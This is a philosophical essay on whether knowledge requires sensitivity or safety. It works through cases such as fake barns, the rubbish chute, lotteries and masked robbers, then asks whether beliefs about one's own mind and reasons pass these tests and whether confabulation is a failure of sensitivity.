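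Topey's diagnosis fits this intuition. For "There is a red barn" to be true, the front must be red and the inside must be that of a barn. The visitor's belief responds to the colour of the front but not to what is inside. Conjunctions raise the same problem. Suppose a man correctly guesses the exact number of stars in the Milky Way and believes "There are that many stars and my left shoelace is untied." The easiest way for this to be false is for his shoelace to be tied, and then he wouldn't believe it. So his belief is sensitive, although half of it is a guess. Topey proposes testing each ingredient separately. The man fails this test because he would still have believed the conjunction if the number of stars had been different.

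The remedy clearly works for the stars, but less clearly for the barn. In Kripke's story, an object without the inside of a barn would have been green, so the visitor wouldn't have believed that it was a red barn. To get the verdict Topey wants, we have to suppose that the inside is different but the front is still red, and that may not be the closest possibility in which the inside is different.

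Topey also uses sensitivity to say when a belief is true by more than accident, rather than to define knowledge. A belief qualifies if it is sensitive to each of its ingredients. It also qualifies if the truth of another qualifying belief guarantees its truth, and the person takes her grounds for that other belief to support this one too. For example, jurors who have seen strong evidence of guilt believe that nobody framed the defendant by planting all of it. This belief is insensitive, because the jurors would have seen the same evidence if someone had. But their belief that the defendant is guilty is sensitive, and they take their grounds for it to rule out the plot too. Topey therefore counts their belief that nobody framed the defendant as true by more than accident, and likewise my belief that I'm not a handless brain in a vat. Whether such beliefs amount to knowledge may also depend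 on whether the person is reasonable in holding them.

### Rubbish in the basement

Sosa objected that sensitivity rules out knowledge by induction (reasoning from past cases to new ones). Zhao (2025), in *On Mentioning Belief-Formation Methods in Sensitivity Subjunctives*, quotes Pritchard's version of Sosa's example. Ernie drops a bag of rubbish down the chute in his block of flats, and a few moments later believes that it is in the basement. He knows that the chute is well maintained and has never failed. He seems to know where the bag is. But if it had snagged on the way down, he would still believe that it had arrived, so his belief isn't sensitive. If he doesn't know where the bag is, we know very little of what we infer from experience and haven't yet checked.

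According to one reply, the chute is so reliable that a snag would be a bigger departure from what actually happened than Ernie getting distracted and never dropping the bag, or someone having closed the chute for maintenance. So in the nearest worlds where the bag isn't in the basement, Ernie doesn't believe that it is, and his belief is sensitive after all.

Becker and Roush reply instead that Ernie knows only that the bag is *very likely* in the basement. Zhao finds this implausible, because we say we know the sun will rise tomorrow, not merely that it very likely will. Their reply does fit what we say about lottery tickets, since the woman who hasn't seen the result knows that she very probably lost. But people generally think that Ernie knows the bag is in the basement and that the woman doesn't know she lost, and this reply treats the two cases alike.

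The repairs for closure don't help with Ernie's case either. His beliefs that the chute is well maintained and has never failed are sensitive, but as Zhao points out, they don't *imply* that today's bag got through. Topey suggests that induction may not be a real counterexample, and cites one of the philosophers who give the reply about the nearest world. Whether induction counts against sensitivity therefore depends largely on that reply.

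### Where does the method go?

Zhao argues that the reply about the nearest world forgets why Nozick brought in methods. There are two places to mention the method in condition 3:

- **In the "if" part:** if *p* were false and S used method M, S wouldn't believe *p*.
- **In the "then" part:** if *p* were false, S wouldn't believe *p* by method M.

Part of Ernie's method is seeing the bag go down the chute. If we put the method in the "if" part of the sensitivity condition, we can consider only worlds in which he sees this, which excludes worlds where he gets distracted. If the bag isn't in the basement in such a world, it must have snagged. Ernie would still believe it was in the basement, so his belief is insensitive. If we put the method in the "then" part, we can consider the world where he never drops the bag. In that world he doesn't use his actual method to form the belief that the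 bag is in the basement, so his belief is sensitive.

That seems to favour putting the method in the "then" part, but Zhao has a case in which doing so gives the wrong result. Suppose that the grandmother who sees her grandson has such bad eyesight that she could mistake a sick person for a healthy one. She doesn't know that he is well. If he were ill, she would again have only her family's word that he was well. She wouldn't believe it *by looking*, so she meets the condition, even though looking wouldn't have shown her that he was ill. If we put the method in the "if" part, we have to imagine her looking at him while he is ill. She would still think that he was well, so she fails the condition, as she should.

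Each version gets one case right and the other wrong. A defender could say that sensitivity is only one requirement for knowledge, and that the grandmother fails another, such as having decent eyesight. Zhao answers that sensitivity was supposed to exclude lucky true beliefs, and there is little reason to want it if it doesn't. This seems too quick, because a condition can be worth having even if it excludes only some of them. But the defender still has to explain what the other requirement is. Baumann suggests that the right place for the method may vary from case to case, which Zhao would call ad hoc.

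The same choice arises for the tenant. Suppose that if price hadn't been her reason, she would have given the stock answer without thinking back. If we put the method in the "then" part, she passes no matter how bad she is at telling one reason from another in memory. If we put it in the "if" part, we have to ask what she would have concluded by thinking back, which is what we wanted to find out.

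Even when we have settled where to put the method, we still have to say what it is. Black and Murphy point out that if the method is "vision in exactly these circumstances", every belief formed by it comes out sensitive. If it is just "vision", knowing that there is a dog in front of me becomes difficult. Baumann thinks that Nozick's defenders and critics can each describe the method to get the verdict they want, and that neither side has an argument for its own description. Those who prefer safety have to describe methods too. Williamson describes them in very fine detail, and he denies that people can always tell which method they are using, just as he argues that they can't always tell even whether they feel cold.

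### Truths that could not have been false

Suppose a man tosses a coin to decide whether to believe that 42 × 17 = 714 or that 32 ÷ 0.67 = 40. Because of how it lands, he believes the first, which is true. He doesn't know it, but 42 × 17 is 714 in every possible world, so his belief is trivially sensitive on the standard account of counterfactuals. Nozick admitted that condition 3 doesn't rule out any beliefs in necessary truths.

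Roush gives logical truths a separate test. To know that *q* implies *p*, a person must come to believe *p* if she comes to believe *q*, and give up *q* if she gives up *p*. Brueckner objects that the person might have these habits only because she read about the implication in a supermarket tabloid. Roush correctly answers that stubbornly believing a headline isn't the same as having the habits, but she also accepts that a person with the right habits needs neither a proof nor any grasp of why the implication holds.

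Topey prefers to widen the range of worlds. On this view, when the question is whether one's own beliefs are true by luck, the relevant worlds are those that one can't definitively rule out by reasoning alone, even if they are impossible. If it had turned out that 42 × 17 wasn't 714, the coin would presumably have landed the same way, so the man's belief is insensitive. Barker and Adams instead replace the standard account of counterfactuals with one on which a counterfactual with an impossible "if" part isn't automatically true.

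### Safety

Safety is the rival condition that the person could not easily have believed *p* falsely. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* sets out three versions:

- **Sosa:** if S were to believe *p*, *p* would be true. He reads this as requiring that *p* be true in *every* close world in which S believes it by the same method.
- **Williamson:** S could not easily have been wrong in a similar case. In some of his formulations, this also covers beliefs in similar propositions, held on similar grounds. He doesn't offer it as a recipe for finding out whether someone knows, because we decide which cases are similar partly by asking whether the person knows.
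- **Pritchard:** S's belief, formed in the same way, is true in all of the very closest worlds and in most of the other nearby ones. He therefore tolerates a few errors that Sosa and Williamson don't.

In symbols, sensitivity is ¬*p* > ¬B*p*, and Sosa's safety is B*p* > *p*. Each is the contrapositive of the other (the contrapositive of "if A, then B" is "if not B, then not A"). With an ordinary "if" they would be equivalent, but a counterfactual can be true when its contrapositive is false, as an example from David Lewis shows. Olga went to a party, and Boris wanted to go but stayed at home to avoid her. "If Boris had gone, Olga would still have gone" is true, but "If Olga hadn't gone, Boris would still not have gone" is false, because he would have gone happily. The two can differ because we judge the first by considering worlds where Boris goes and the second by considering worlds where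 Olga doesn't.

To test whether my belief that I'm not in a vat is sensitive, we have to consider a world where I am in one, however remote, but to test whether it is safe, we consider only worlds close to the actual one. If worlds where I'm in a vat are as remote as we suppose, I couldn't easily have been in one, so my belief is safe.

Safety preserves closure. Suppose my belief in *p* is safe, *p* implies *q*, and I believe *q* because I deduced it from *p*. In every close world where I believe *q* on this basis, I also believe *p*. Since my belief in *p* is safe, *p* is true in all those worlds, and so *q* is too. Roush accepts this reasoning but thinks it makes knowledge too easy to get, since I would know that I'm not in a vat provided that vats are in fact remote, even though I have done nothing to check that they are.

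The red barn case shows how much the argument depends on the deduction. The visitor couldn't easily have been wrong that there was a *red* barn, because all the fakes are green. She could easily have been wrong that there was a barn if she believed it just by looking, but not if she deduced it from there being a red barn. Sosa's version therefore keeps closure, but it implies that she knows both things, which was the result Becker complained about. Williamson's broader version can imply that she knows neither, since she could easily have believed falsely, on similar grounds, that there was a *green* barn.

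Safety handles Ernie's case well. If the chute is reliable, the bag doesn't snag in any close world, so he knows that the bag is in the basement. The woman with the lottery ticket doesn't know that she lost, because the world in which she wins is close. For both results to hold, closeness can't simply be a matter of probability, since bags probably snag more often than tickets win. Nearly every belief about the future has some chance of being false, so if any chance of error made a belief unsafe, we would know almost nothing about the future.

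Williamson accepts that a belief can be safe even when it is improbable. If I name whichever ticket will win "Lucky", I can know in advance that Lucky will win, although its chances are no better than any other ticket's. John Hawthorne and Maria Lasonen-Aarnio show that a problem remains even if only a *high* chance of error makes a belief unsafe. I might safely believe each of a thousand things about next year, while the chance that at least one of them is false is very high. I would then know each of them but not know that all of them are true.

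Necessary truths are a problem for Sosa's version too. The man with the coin couldn't have believed falsely that 42 × 17 = 714, so his belief is trivially safe. Williamson and Pritchard avoid this by also counting errors about other propositions. The coin could easily have led him to the false belief that 32 ÷ 0.67 = 40, so he doesn't know that 42 × 17 = 714.

### Knowledge without safety, and safety without knowledge

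Juan Comesaña argued in 2005 that people can know things that they don't believe safely. Andy is giving a Halloween party at a house that is hard to find, so he has Judy stand at a crossroads and send guests down the left-hand road. He doesn't want Michael to come, so if Michael turns up, Judy is to give him the same directions and then phone Andy, who will move the party. A guest seriously considers coming disguised as Michael but decides against it. Judy tells him that the party is down the left-hand road, and it is. He seems to know where the party is. Yet he could easily have worn the disguise, and then he would have believed the same thing on Judy's word and been wrong.

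*Is Knowledge Safe?* (Baumann 2008) gives a similar case. Two bank robbers, Gottit and Nogood, each wear a perfect mask of the other. Frank sees a robber with Nogood's face run out of a bank. The mask slips, which has never happened before, and Frank sees that the robber is Gottit. Baumann says that Frank clearly knows this. But Frank could easily have seen Nogood in his Gottit mask and mistaken him for Gottit.

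A defender of safety might say that worlds in which Nogood wears the mask aren't close, or that Frank uses a different method in them. Baumann doubts that anyone can say why without making safety trivial. If we exclude those worlds just because the person Frank sees isn't really Gottit, we are excluding them because Frank's belief is false in them, and by that standard every true belief is safe. This is a good point, but it doesn't cover every reply, because seeing a mask slip to reveal a face is different from seeing a face, and Frank could tell the two apart. In Comesaña's case, the only such difference is the clothes the guest is wearing when he asks Judy, so that case seems harder for safety to handle.

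Neither case helps sensitivity. If the party hadn't been down the left-hand road, it would most likely have been because the guest had come dressed as Michael, and he would still have believed Judy. If the robber hadn't been Gottit, he would probably have been Nogood in a Gottit mask, and Frank would still have thought the robber was Gottit.

A belief can also be safe when it doesn't seem to be knowledge. The grandmother with bad eyesight sees her grandson only when he is well enough to visit, so there may be no close world in which she looks at him and wrongly believes he is well. Her belief is then safe on Sosa's version, although she can't tell whether he is well. More generally, Topey points out that if *p* is true and S believes it in all nearby worlds, the belief is safe whether or not it responds to the fact that *p*. Christian Piller makes a related criticism in *Beware of Safety*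 (2019). He distinguishes a belief's being safely true from a person's being safe from error, and argues that we should care about the second, which requires being sensitive to the relevant differences.

Suppose the tenant with the stock answer has always chosen flats on price and couldn't easily have chosen this one for any other reason. Her belief that she chose it on price is then true in every close world, so it is safe, but it is still insensitive. Safety is therefore the wrong test of whether her report depends on her reason, even if it better explains how Ernie knows where his rubbish is.

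The table gives the verdicts of both conditions. "Sensitive" has the method in the "if" part unless the entry says otherwise.

| Belief | Sensitive? | Safe? | Does the person seem to know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I have hands | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| I am not a handless brain in a vat | No | Yes, if vats are remote | Disputed |
| There is a barn (just from looking) | No | No | No |
| There is a red barn | Yes, but perhaps not if we test each ingredient | Yes for Sosa, no on Williamson's broader version | Most say no |
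| The rubbish is in the basement | No; yes with the method in the "then" part | Yes, if the chute couldn't easily have failed | Yes |
| My lottery ticket lost (from the odds) | No | No | No |
| My grandson is well (bad eyesight) | No; yes with the method in the "then" part | Yes for Sosa, if he visits only when well | No |
| 42 × 17 = 714 (from a coin toss) | Yes, trivially | Yes for Sosa, no for Williamson and Pritchard | No |
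| The party is down the left-hand road | Probably not | No | Yes, according to Comesaña |
| The robber is Gottit | Probably not | No, unless seeing the mask slip is a separate method | Yes |
| I chose the flat for its price (stock answer, fixed habits) | No | Yes | Doubtful |

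## Do beliefs about one's own mind pass the test?

The tenant with the stock answer fails condition 3, but some beliefs about one's own mind can hardly fail it. Whether a belief fails depends largely on how closely it is tied to the state it is about.

### Thoughts that make themselves true

Suppose I judge that I am now thinking that writing requires concentration. The philosopher Tyler Burge argued in 1988 that making such a judgement makes it true. He called these judgements "basic self-knowledge", and the lecture notes *Burge on 'basic self-knowledge'* (2004) compare them to "I exist", which is true whenever anyone says it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Status of Self-Verifying Judgments* explains that I can't make the judgement without having the thought, just as I can't write "I am thinking that water is wet" without writing "water is wet".

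If I were thinking only about lunch, I would not judge that I am thinking that writing requires concentration, because making that judgement involves having that thought. So my belief meets condition 3 and is sensitive. It is also safe, because I could not make this judgement and be wrong in any possible world, even one where I am a brain in a vat.

My belief that I am thinking that writing requires concentration isn't trivially sensitive, unlike the coin-tosser's belief about 42 × 17, because I could easily have been thinking something else. But it may become trivially sensitive if we put the method in the "if" part of the condition. Suppose my method is to ask myself whether I am thinking that writing requires concentration. Asking the question already brings the thought to mind, at least in a loose sense of "thinking", so there may be no world in which I use the method and am not thinking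 it.

Some philosophers doubt that infallibility is enough to make a judgement knowledge. Burge answers that we are entitled to these judgements because we couldn't examine our own reasons critically without knowing what we think. Christopher Peacocke suspects the reverse, that we can rely on the judgements in critical reasoning only because we are already entitled to them. Nozick doesn't have to settle this dispute, since none of his four conditions is about justification.

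Very few beliefs are like this. Paul Boghossian pointed out that Burge's explanation covers only present-tense judgements about passing thoughts. Judging that I am afraid doesn't make me afraid, and judging that I was thinking about water a minute ago doesn't make it true that I was.

Beliefs about sensations don't come with this guarantee either, although they are usually sensitive. *The Evil Demon in the Lab* discusses a case, credited to Rogers Albritton, that is much like Churchland's spy. Members of a fraternity show a student a razor, blindfold him and say they will draw it across his throat, but touch him with an icicle instead. For a moment he believes he is in pain. Now suppose they use the razor and it hurts. His belief is true but insensitive, because he was expecting pain and would have believed he was in pain for that first moment even if he had felt only cold.

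One could reply that the student is relying on what the others told him rather than introspecting. *The Evil Demon in the Lab* answers that this only moves the mistake to another introspective judgement. A more reflective student would also judge, by introspection, that he had detected his pain by introspection, and if the reply is right, that judgement would be false.

### Beliefs about what one believes

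The philosopher Alex Byrne turns Evans's remark about the third world war into a rule: if *p*, believe that you believe that *p*. To find out whether I believe it is raining, I look outside, and if I find that it is, I conclude that I believe it.

Although this looks like a bad inference, because it often rains without my believing that it does, I can apply the rule only once I have taken it to be raining. If that involves believing that it is raining, my conclusion about myself is bound to be true. For example, if what I hear on the window is a neighbour's sprinkler, I still believe that it is raining, so my conclusion is true even though I am wrong about the weather.

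The resulting belief is sensitive. If I didn't believe it was raining and considered the question in the same way, I wouldn't conclude that it is raining, so I would have nothing to apply the rule to. The belief also meets condition 4, because if I do believe it is raining and consider the question, I will normally conclude that I believe it.

Roche's dissertation *Self-Knowledge – A Defense of an Extrospective Account* (2013) is sympathetic to Byrne but objects to his assumption that judging something is enough for believing it. A father might read the accident statistics and sincerely judge that his son drives as safely as his daughter, yet lie awake whenever his son has the car and never when his daughter does. If believing something involves being disposed to act and feel accordingly, he may not believe what he judges, but following the rule leads him to conclude that he does. Even a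 father who does believe it could fail condition 3, because in the nearest world where he lacks the belief, he may read the same statistics, make the same judgement and lie awake.

Sydney Shoemaker proposes a closer connection. G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though it could be true. A rational person who believes that it is raining will avoid thinking this. Shoemaker concludes that if a person is rational and has the concept of belief, believing that it is raining already amounts to believing that one believes it. Philosophers call such views constitutive because on these views the belief about one's belief is not a separate state that detects it.

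Such a view doesn't automatically make every belief about one's beliefs sensitive. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes self-intimation (if I am in a state, I know that I am) from infallibility (if I believe that I am in a state, I am). Moore's sentence supports a limited form of self-intimation, on which if I believed that it was raining, I would believe that I believed it. That is close to condition 4, but condition 3 requires that if I didn't believe that it was raining, I wouldn't believe that I did.

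In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kate's therapist wrongly tells her that she distrusts her mother, and she believes him. Shoemaker can say that Kate's method differs from the one I use when I believe that I believe something simply because I do believe it. Without that belief, I wouldn't think I had it, at least not by that method. Other philosophers reverse Shoemaker's view and hold that taking oneself to believe something can make it true that one does, in which case condition 3 can't fail.

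Cross's *Skeptical Success* describes a sceptic who argues that you may not know you have hands, because knowledge requires belief and maybe you don't even believe you have hands. Hardly anyone finds this troubling. An obvious explanation is that your belief that you believe you have hands is sensitive, because if you didn't believe you had hands, you wouldn't think that you believed it. By contrast, your belief that you aren't a brain in a vat is insensitive, because you would still hold it if you were one.

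Cross prefers an explanation like the one DeRose gave for the deluded dog. Unlike the vat hypothesis, "maybe you don't even believe it" doesn't explain how you came to be mistaken. This also fits the father's case. If we tell him that he may not really believe his son is a safe driver, and only thinks he does because he has read the statistics, he has something to worry about.

### Would Oscar notice if his thoughts had changed?

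Many philosophers are externalists about thought, which means they hold that what a person is thinking depends partly on their surroundings. This makes it puzzling how anyone could know their own thoughts just by reflecting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* illustrates this with Oscar, who lives on Earth and often thinks about water. Twin Earth looks just like Earth, but the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different substance, "twater". Someone moves Oscar there while he is asleep. At first his "water" thoughts are still about water. After some years, externalists often say, they become thoughts about twater, and he doesn't notice any change.

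Suppose Oscar is still on Earth and judges that he is thinking that water is wet. The nearest world in which this is false is probably one where he is thinking about something else, and there he wouldn't make the judgement. Even if we consider a world where he has lived on Twin Earth for years, he would correctly judge there that he was thinking that *twater* is wet. He would use the same words, but the concept in his judgement would have changed along with the concept in his thought. So his actual belief is still sensitive.

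Oscar can't tell the two situations apart. *The Epistemological Bases of the Slow Switching Argument* notes that it isn't clear which principle about knowledge the argument from such cases relies on. The principle can't be condition 3. It could be something like Goldman's discrimination requirement, but then the twater possibility has to be relevant, and it normally isn't for someone who has never been near Twin Earth.

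Anthony Brueckner argued that if Oscar knows he is thinking about water, then by closure he should also know that he isn't thinking about twater. Suppose Oscar thinks of twater as "the liquid on that other planet". If someone had moved him there long ago, he would still believe he was on Earth and deny that he was thinking about the other planet's liquid. So his belief that he isn't thinking about twater is insensitive, like my belief that I'm not a handless brain in a vat, and the dispute about closure arises again.

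Beliefs about past thoughts are a harder case. *Deference and Self-Knowledge* recounts a version of Boghossian's story in which someone moves a man called Smith back and forth between Earth and Twin Earth several times, then tells him about the moves but not their dates. Smith still can't be wrong about what he is thinking now, but he can't tell whether last year's thoughts were about water or twater. Suppose he is on Earth and correctly believes that he was thinking about water last year. Unlike the rest of us, he could realistically have been on Twin Earth then, and if he had been, he might well believe the same thing now.

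### "My belief is not false"

Jonathan Vogel and Ernest Sosa object that some ordinary beliefs about one's own beliefs can never be sensitive. Wallbridge (2016), in *Sensitivity and Higher-Order Knowledge*, recounts Vogel's example. Your honest friend Omar is wearing shiny white shoes and tells you that he bought them yesterday. You know that he has new shoes. If you think about it, you also seem to know that you don't *falsely* believe that he has new shoes.

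Let *p* be "Omar has new shoes". Vogel takes the second belief to be ¬(B*p* and ¬*p*), that you don't falsely believe *p*. If it were false, you would believe that Omar had new shoes when he didn't. But people take whatever they believe to be true, so you would still think that you didn't falsely believe it. The same reasoning works for any *p*. Sosa found this sort of counterexample "conclusive".

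In that situation you would still be right that you believed Omar had new shoes, and wrong only about the shoes. So the trouble doesn't come from your knowledge of your own mind. Still, if we do know such things, sensitivity can't be necessary for knowledge.

Kelly Becker and Joe Salerno replied separately that Vogel misdescribes what you know. When you say that your belief isn't false, you mean that you have a *true belief* (B*p* and *p*). If this were false, either you wouldn't believe that Omar had new shoes or he wouldn't have any. In the second case you also wouldn't believe that he had them, because your belief about the shoes is sensitive. So in both cases you wouldn't think that you had a true belief about them.

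Guido Melchior objects that, on this reply, you can know "I have a true belief that *p*" but not "I don't falsely believe that *p*". The first claim implies the second, which is weaker and so should be easier to know.

Wallbridge argues that even the weaker belief is sensitive once we consider what you base it on. Omar is honest and knows about his own shoes, so if you had falsely believed that they were new, it would most likely have been for some other reason, such as seeing them from a distance. You would still think that your belief wasn't false, but not on the basis of what Omar told you. This puts the method in the "then" part of the sensitivity condition. Wallbridge also suggests a version that puts it in the "if" part, where your method is to go by whatever Omar says about his shoes. If the shoes were old, this method would normally give you the right answer.

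Melchior replies with a case that has only one source. Robinson Crusoe has new shoes, and his only companion on the island can learn this only from him. If the companion had believed it falsely, Crusoe would have misled him. So the companion's belief that he isn't mistaken about the shoes is insensitive, while your corresponding belief about Omar is sensitive, although you both rely on an honest man's word.

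In *Higher-order knowledge and sensitivity*, Bjerring and Gundersen look at how people arrive at such beliefs. I notice that it is raining, I notice that I believe it is raining, and I conclude from the two that my belief is true. This inference satisfies Nozick's principle for knowledge by deduction, because the conclusion adds nothing to the two premises together. If the conclusion were false, I wouldn't believe both premises.

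I could deduce Vogel's version without considering my own beliefs. "It is raining" entails that either it is raining or I don't believe it is, which is equivalent to "I don't falsely believe that it is raining". Bjerring and Gundersen point out that I could do the same with anyone's beliefs. If I know that my wife's favourite tea is Darjeeling, I can deduce that Donald Trump doesn't falsely believe that it is. But I haven't learned anything about his beliefs, and he presumably has none about her tea. This makes it less worrying that Vogel's version is insensitive. However, this reply won't satisfy anyone committed to closure, because Bjerring and Gundersen accept that I can know that I have a true belief without knowing that I don't have a false one.

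Becker, in *Dretskean Sensitivity and Higher-Level Knowledge*, now defends the weaker claim too, by testing your reasons instead of your belief. You think that you aren't mistaken about the shoes because Omar isn't lying or confused. You think that because he is trustworthy, and you think he is trustworthy because he has told you the truth so often. Each reason has to track only what it directly supports:

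1. If you were mistaken about the shoes, Omar would be lying or confused.
2. If he were lying or confused, he wouldn't be trustworthy.
3. If he weren't trustworthy, you wouldn't have had all that good experience of him.

Two counterfactuals can't always be combined to yield a third. If J. Edgar Hoover had been born Russian, he would have been a communist, and if he had been a communist, he would have been a traitor. It doesn't follow that if he had been born Russian, he would have been a traitor. Similarly, we need not accept the clearly false conclusion that if you were mistaken about the shoes, you wouldn't have had that experience.

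The second step is the hard one to accept. Becker says that trustworthy people don't say false things about plain facts they are well placed to know, but also that if you were mistaken about the shoes, Omar would be both trustworthy and wrong. These claims are consistent because they concern different worlds. But if an honest man can misspeak about his shoes in one of these worlds, it isn't obvious why a similar slip in the other would make him untrustworthy. Becker admits that some people will find this contentious.

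### Feeling cold

Vogel's objection is about whether our beliefs are true, but Timothy Williamson argues that we can't always know even how we feel. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), he imagines someone who feels freezing cold at dawn, warms up very slowly and feels hot by noon. All morning she attends carefully to whether she feels cold. We divide the morning into milliseconds, of which there are 21.6 million if it lasts six hours. Then suppose:

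1. At dawn she feels cold.
2. Whenever she feels cold, she knows that she does.
3. If she knows at one moment that she feels cold, she still feels cold a millisecond later.

She feels cold at dawn, so by claim 2 she knows that she does, and by claim 3 she still feels cold a millisecond later. By claim 2 she knows that as well. Repeating these steps through the morning leads to the conclusion that she feels cold at noon. But she feels hot at noon, so at least one of the three claims is false.

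Williamson rejects the second. He defends the third by arguing that neither her feeling nor her confidence changes noticeably in a millisecond. If she stopped feeling cold at the next moment, she would still be almost as confident that she felt cold, and she would be wrong. So a moment earlier she could easily have been wrong, and therefore didn't know that she felt cold. The requirement that she could not easily have been wrong is a form of safety. Williamson concludes that at some point in the morning she feels cold without being in a position to know it. He calls a state "luminous" if anyone in it is in a position to know that they are, and thinks hardly any states are luminous.

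Condition 3 can be even stricter. Suppose she is slow to notice when she stops feeling cold. In the nearest world where she doesn't feel cold, she may be only just warm enough, and she would still believe that she felt cold. So her belief would be insensitive even at dawn, when she is freezing.

Williamson raises the same kind of problem with a man who slightly underestimates heights. He looks at a two-foot pole and believes that it is less than twenty feet tall, which he surely knows. If the pole weren't less than twenty feet tall, it might be just over, and he would still believe that it was less. Cross suggests testing the grounds for his belief instead. He believes that the pole is under twenty feet because he takes it to be under three, and he wouldn't take a twenty-foot pole to be under three. Similarly, the woman at dawn bases her belief that she feels cold on finding that she is freezing,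 and she wouldn't find that if she were only just warm enough not to feel cold. On this version, she knows that she feels cold at dawn but perhaps not later, when the feeling has almost gone, which seems about right.

The main reply to Williamson is that he treats the feeling and the belief as too independent. Brian Weatherson and Selim Berker both argue, in different ways, that his case for the third claim fails if the two are constitutively connected. If her belief that she feels cold stops exactly when the feeling does, she couldn't easily have been wrong at the last cold moment, because a millisecond later she would no longer have the belief.

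Albritton's student suggests that people's beliefs about their feelings can fail to match those feelings, but he was frightened and had only a moment, while Williamson's subject pays careful attention all morning. So the reply requires a close connection between feeling and belief only in people who are paying attention. Even then, it is hard to believe that anyone's judgement tracks a fading feeling to the millisecond.

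Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare point out that Williamson's argument depends on a feature of knowledge that belief lacks, so one could still claim that people always *believe* they are in such states when they are. According to the notes, there is little reason to make this weaker claim, because the idea that we always know is what made the original claim attractive.

### Why one acted

The tenant's belief that she chose the flat because of the price has none of these guarantees. Her judgement in June doesn't contain her reason in the way that the judgements Burge describes contain the thoughts they are about. Believing in June that she chose on price also can't make it true that she did so in March.

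She could try something like Byrne's rule. When asked why she took the flat, she would consider the flat instead of her own mind, see that it is cheap, and conclude that she took it for the price. But this is much less reliable than the rule for belief. If I decide that it is raining, I thereby believe it, but if she finds a good reason for taking the flat, it doesn't follow that she took it for that reason. Like the inference from being short of money, this one would have led her to the same answer even if she had taken the flat for its light, so her belief is insensitive.

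*The Evil Demon in the Lab* argues that people who consciously reason their way to a belief, and are aware of doing so, can apparently know by introspection that the belief rests on that reasoning. Wilson's experiments with Nisbett are the usual evidence against such knowledge, but he later made a similar concession. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying that people have privileged access to the causes of their responses when "the conscious self" produces them.

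A tenant who used her bank statement to work out what she could afford, and chose a flat on that basis, may know that evening why she chose it. If she had chosen it for its light, she would probably have been thinking about the light when she decided. But she could also have chosen the flat for its light during the viewing and done the sums afterwards to reassure herself, and the sums might have felt just as decisive. Months later, she would also be relying on her memory.

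A sceptic can therefore trouble her much more easily by suggesting that the price wasn't her reason, and that she is only giving the stock answer, than by suggesting that she doesn't believe she has hands. Only the first suggestion explains how she could have come to be wrong.

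## Is confabulation a failure of sensitivity?

"Confabulation" has at least three definitions in use, and whether it is simply a failure of sensitivity depends partly on which one we choose. If it is, then sensitivity is what separates a tenant who knows her reason from one who makes it up.

### False, ill-grounded or disconnected

Most clinical definitions describe a confabulation as a false report that the speaker doesn't know to be false. In *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, Sven Bernecker objects that a confabulation can be true by luck. A hypochondriac seems to remember having had thyroid cancer, with hardly any evidence. He did have it, but nobody ever detected it. A patient who can no longer remember the facts of his own life may still give the right answer when a doctor asks his age. It would be odd if we had to check his date of birth to know whether he was confabulating.

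One could reply that these patients do say something false, since they imply that they remember. But what they imply is false only because of where their reports come from, so this reply makes the source of a report matter more than its truth.

A false report isn't always a confabulation either. If the tenant chose her flat for the morning light in the kitchen and later recalls it as evening light, she has misremembered, but few people would say that she made up her reason. This is a problem for equating confabulation with insensitivity, because *every* false belief is insensitive. When *p* is false, the closest world where it is false is the actual one, where the person believes it. So we need to ask more broadly whether her report would have varied with her reason.

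William Hirstein's definition replaces falsity with poor justification. Jan confabulates that *p* if she claims that *p*, believes it and is confident of it, and her thought is ill-grounded, which she doesn't know but should. ("Ill-grounded" here means roughly "unjustified", not "lacking grounding" in the causal sense.)

Bernecker thinks the words "but should" exclude too much. The stocking shoppers couldn't have known that position influenced them, so on this definition they weren't confabulating. As *Confabulatory explanations* points out, people learn about position effects by studying psychology, not by introspection. Saying instead that Jan should know under *normal* conditions would make the definition circular. Ordinary biases escape our notice under normal conditions too, so "normal" would have to mean "when not confabulating".

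Bernecker also argues that justification doesn't separate memory from confabulation. Jill remembers that Kennedy died in 1963. Her friends, as a joke, show her plausible evidence that it was 1964. If she keeps believing it was 1963, she is no longer justified, but she still remembers. Confabulators, meanwhile, may tell stories that cohere with their other beliefs, and some theories of justification require only coherence.

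On Bernecker's own definition, a person confabulates when what they seem to remember doesn't depend counterfactually on how they represented the event at the time. Jane, who is severely depressed, later recalls every friendly encounter as an unfriendly one. She meets Jennifer, who really is unfriendly, and afterwards seems to remember that Jennifer was unfriendly. Her apparent memory is true, and the encounter caused it. But if Jane had found Jennifer friendly, she would have the same apparent memory, so she isn't remembering. The tenant who circles the rent on nearly every advertisement is in much the same position.

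The definition requires more than condition 3 does. The memory would have to change to match a wide range of changes to the original experience, and Bernecker borrows Nozick's word "tracks" for this. The idea extends easily to reports about reasons. A tenant confabulates if her stated reason wouldn't have varied with her actual reason.

### True, safe and still confabulated

Suppose a patient with severe memory loss tells every visitor that he had porridge for breakfast. He remembers nothing of the morning, and his answer comes from his childhood, but he gives it as if he remembered eating. The ward has served only porridge for years and has no plans to change. His belief is true and couldn't easily have been false, so it is safe. It is also insensitive, because he would have said "porridge" even if the kitchen had served eggs.

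He seems to be confabulating, but a definition that requires falsity implies that he isn't. Definitions in terms of justification also have difficulty if justification involves reliability, as Hirstein and the philosopher Kourken Michaelian think it does, because this man is very reliable when he says "I had porridge". Michaelian can answer that the man's memory system as a whole is unreliable, since it presumably gets nearly everything else about his day wrong.

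That answer doesn't work for the tenant with the stock answer and fixed habits. Her memory may be excellent in general, and she has always chosen flats on price, so what she says about her reason is true and reliable. Only the counterfactual dependence definition implies that she confabulates. I think whether that is the right result depends on what she takes herself to be doing. If she means "I always go by price, so I must have done so here", she is drawing a sensible conclusion, and it would be strange to call this confabulation. If she takes herself to be recalling the decision, she is like the man with the porridge.

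### Lewis's censor and his cat

In an earlier example, a tenant does remember choosing on price, but she would have fallen back on the stock answer, without noticing, if there had been no such decision to remember. Her report is insensitive if remembering and falling back on the stock answer count as one method. Yet she has made nothing up, and it seems unfair to call her a confabulator because of what she would have done.

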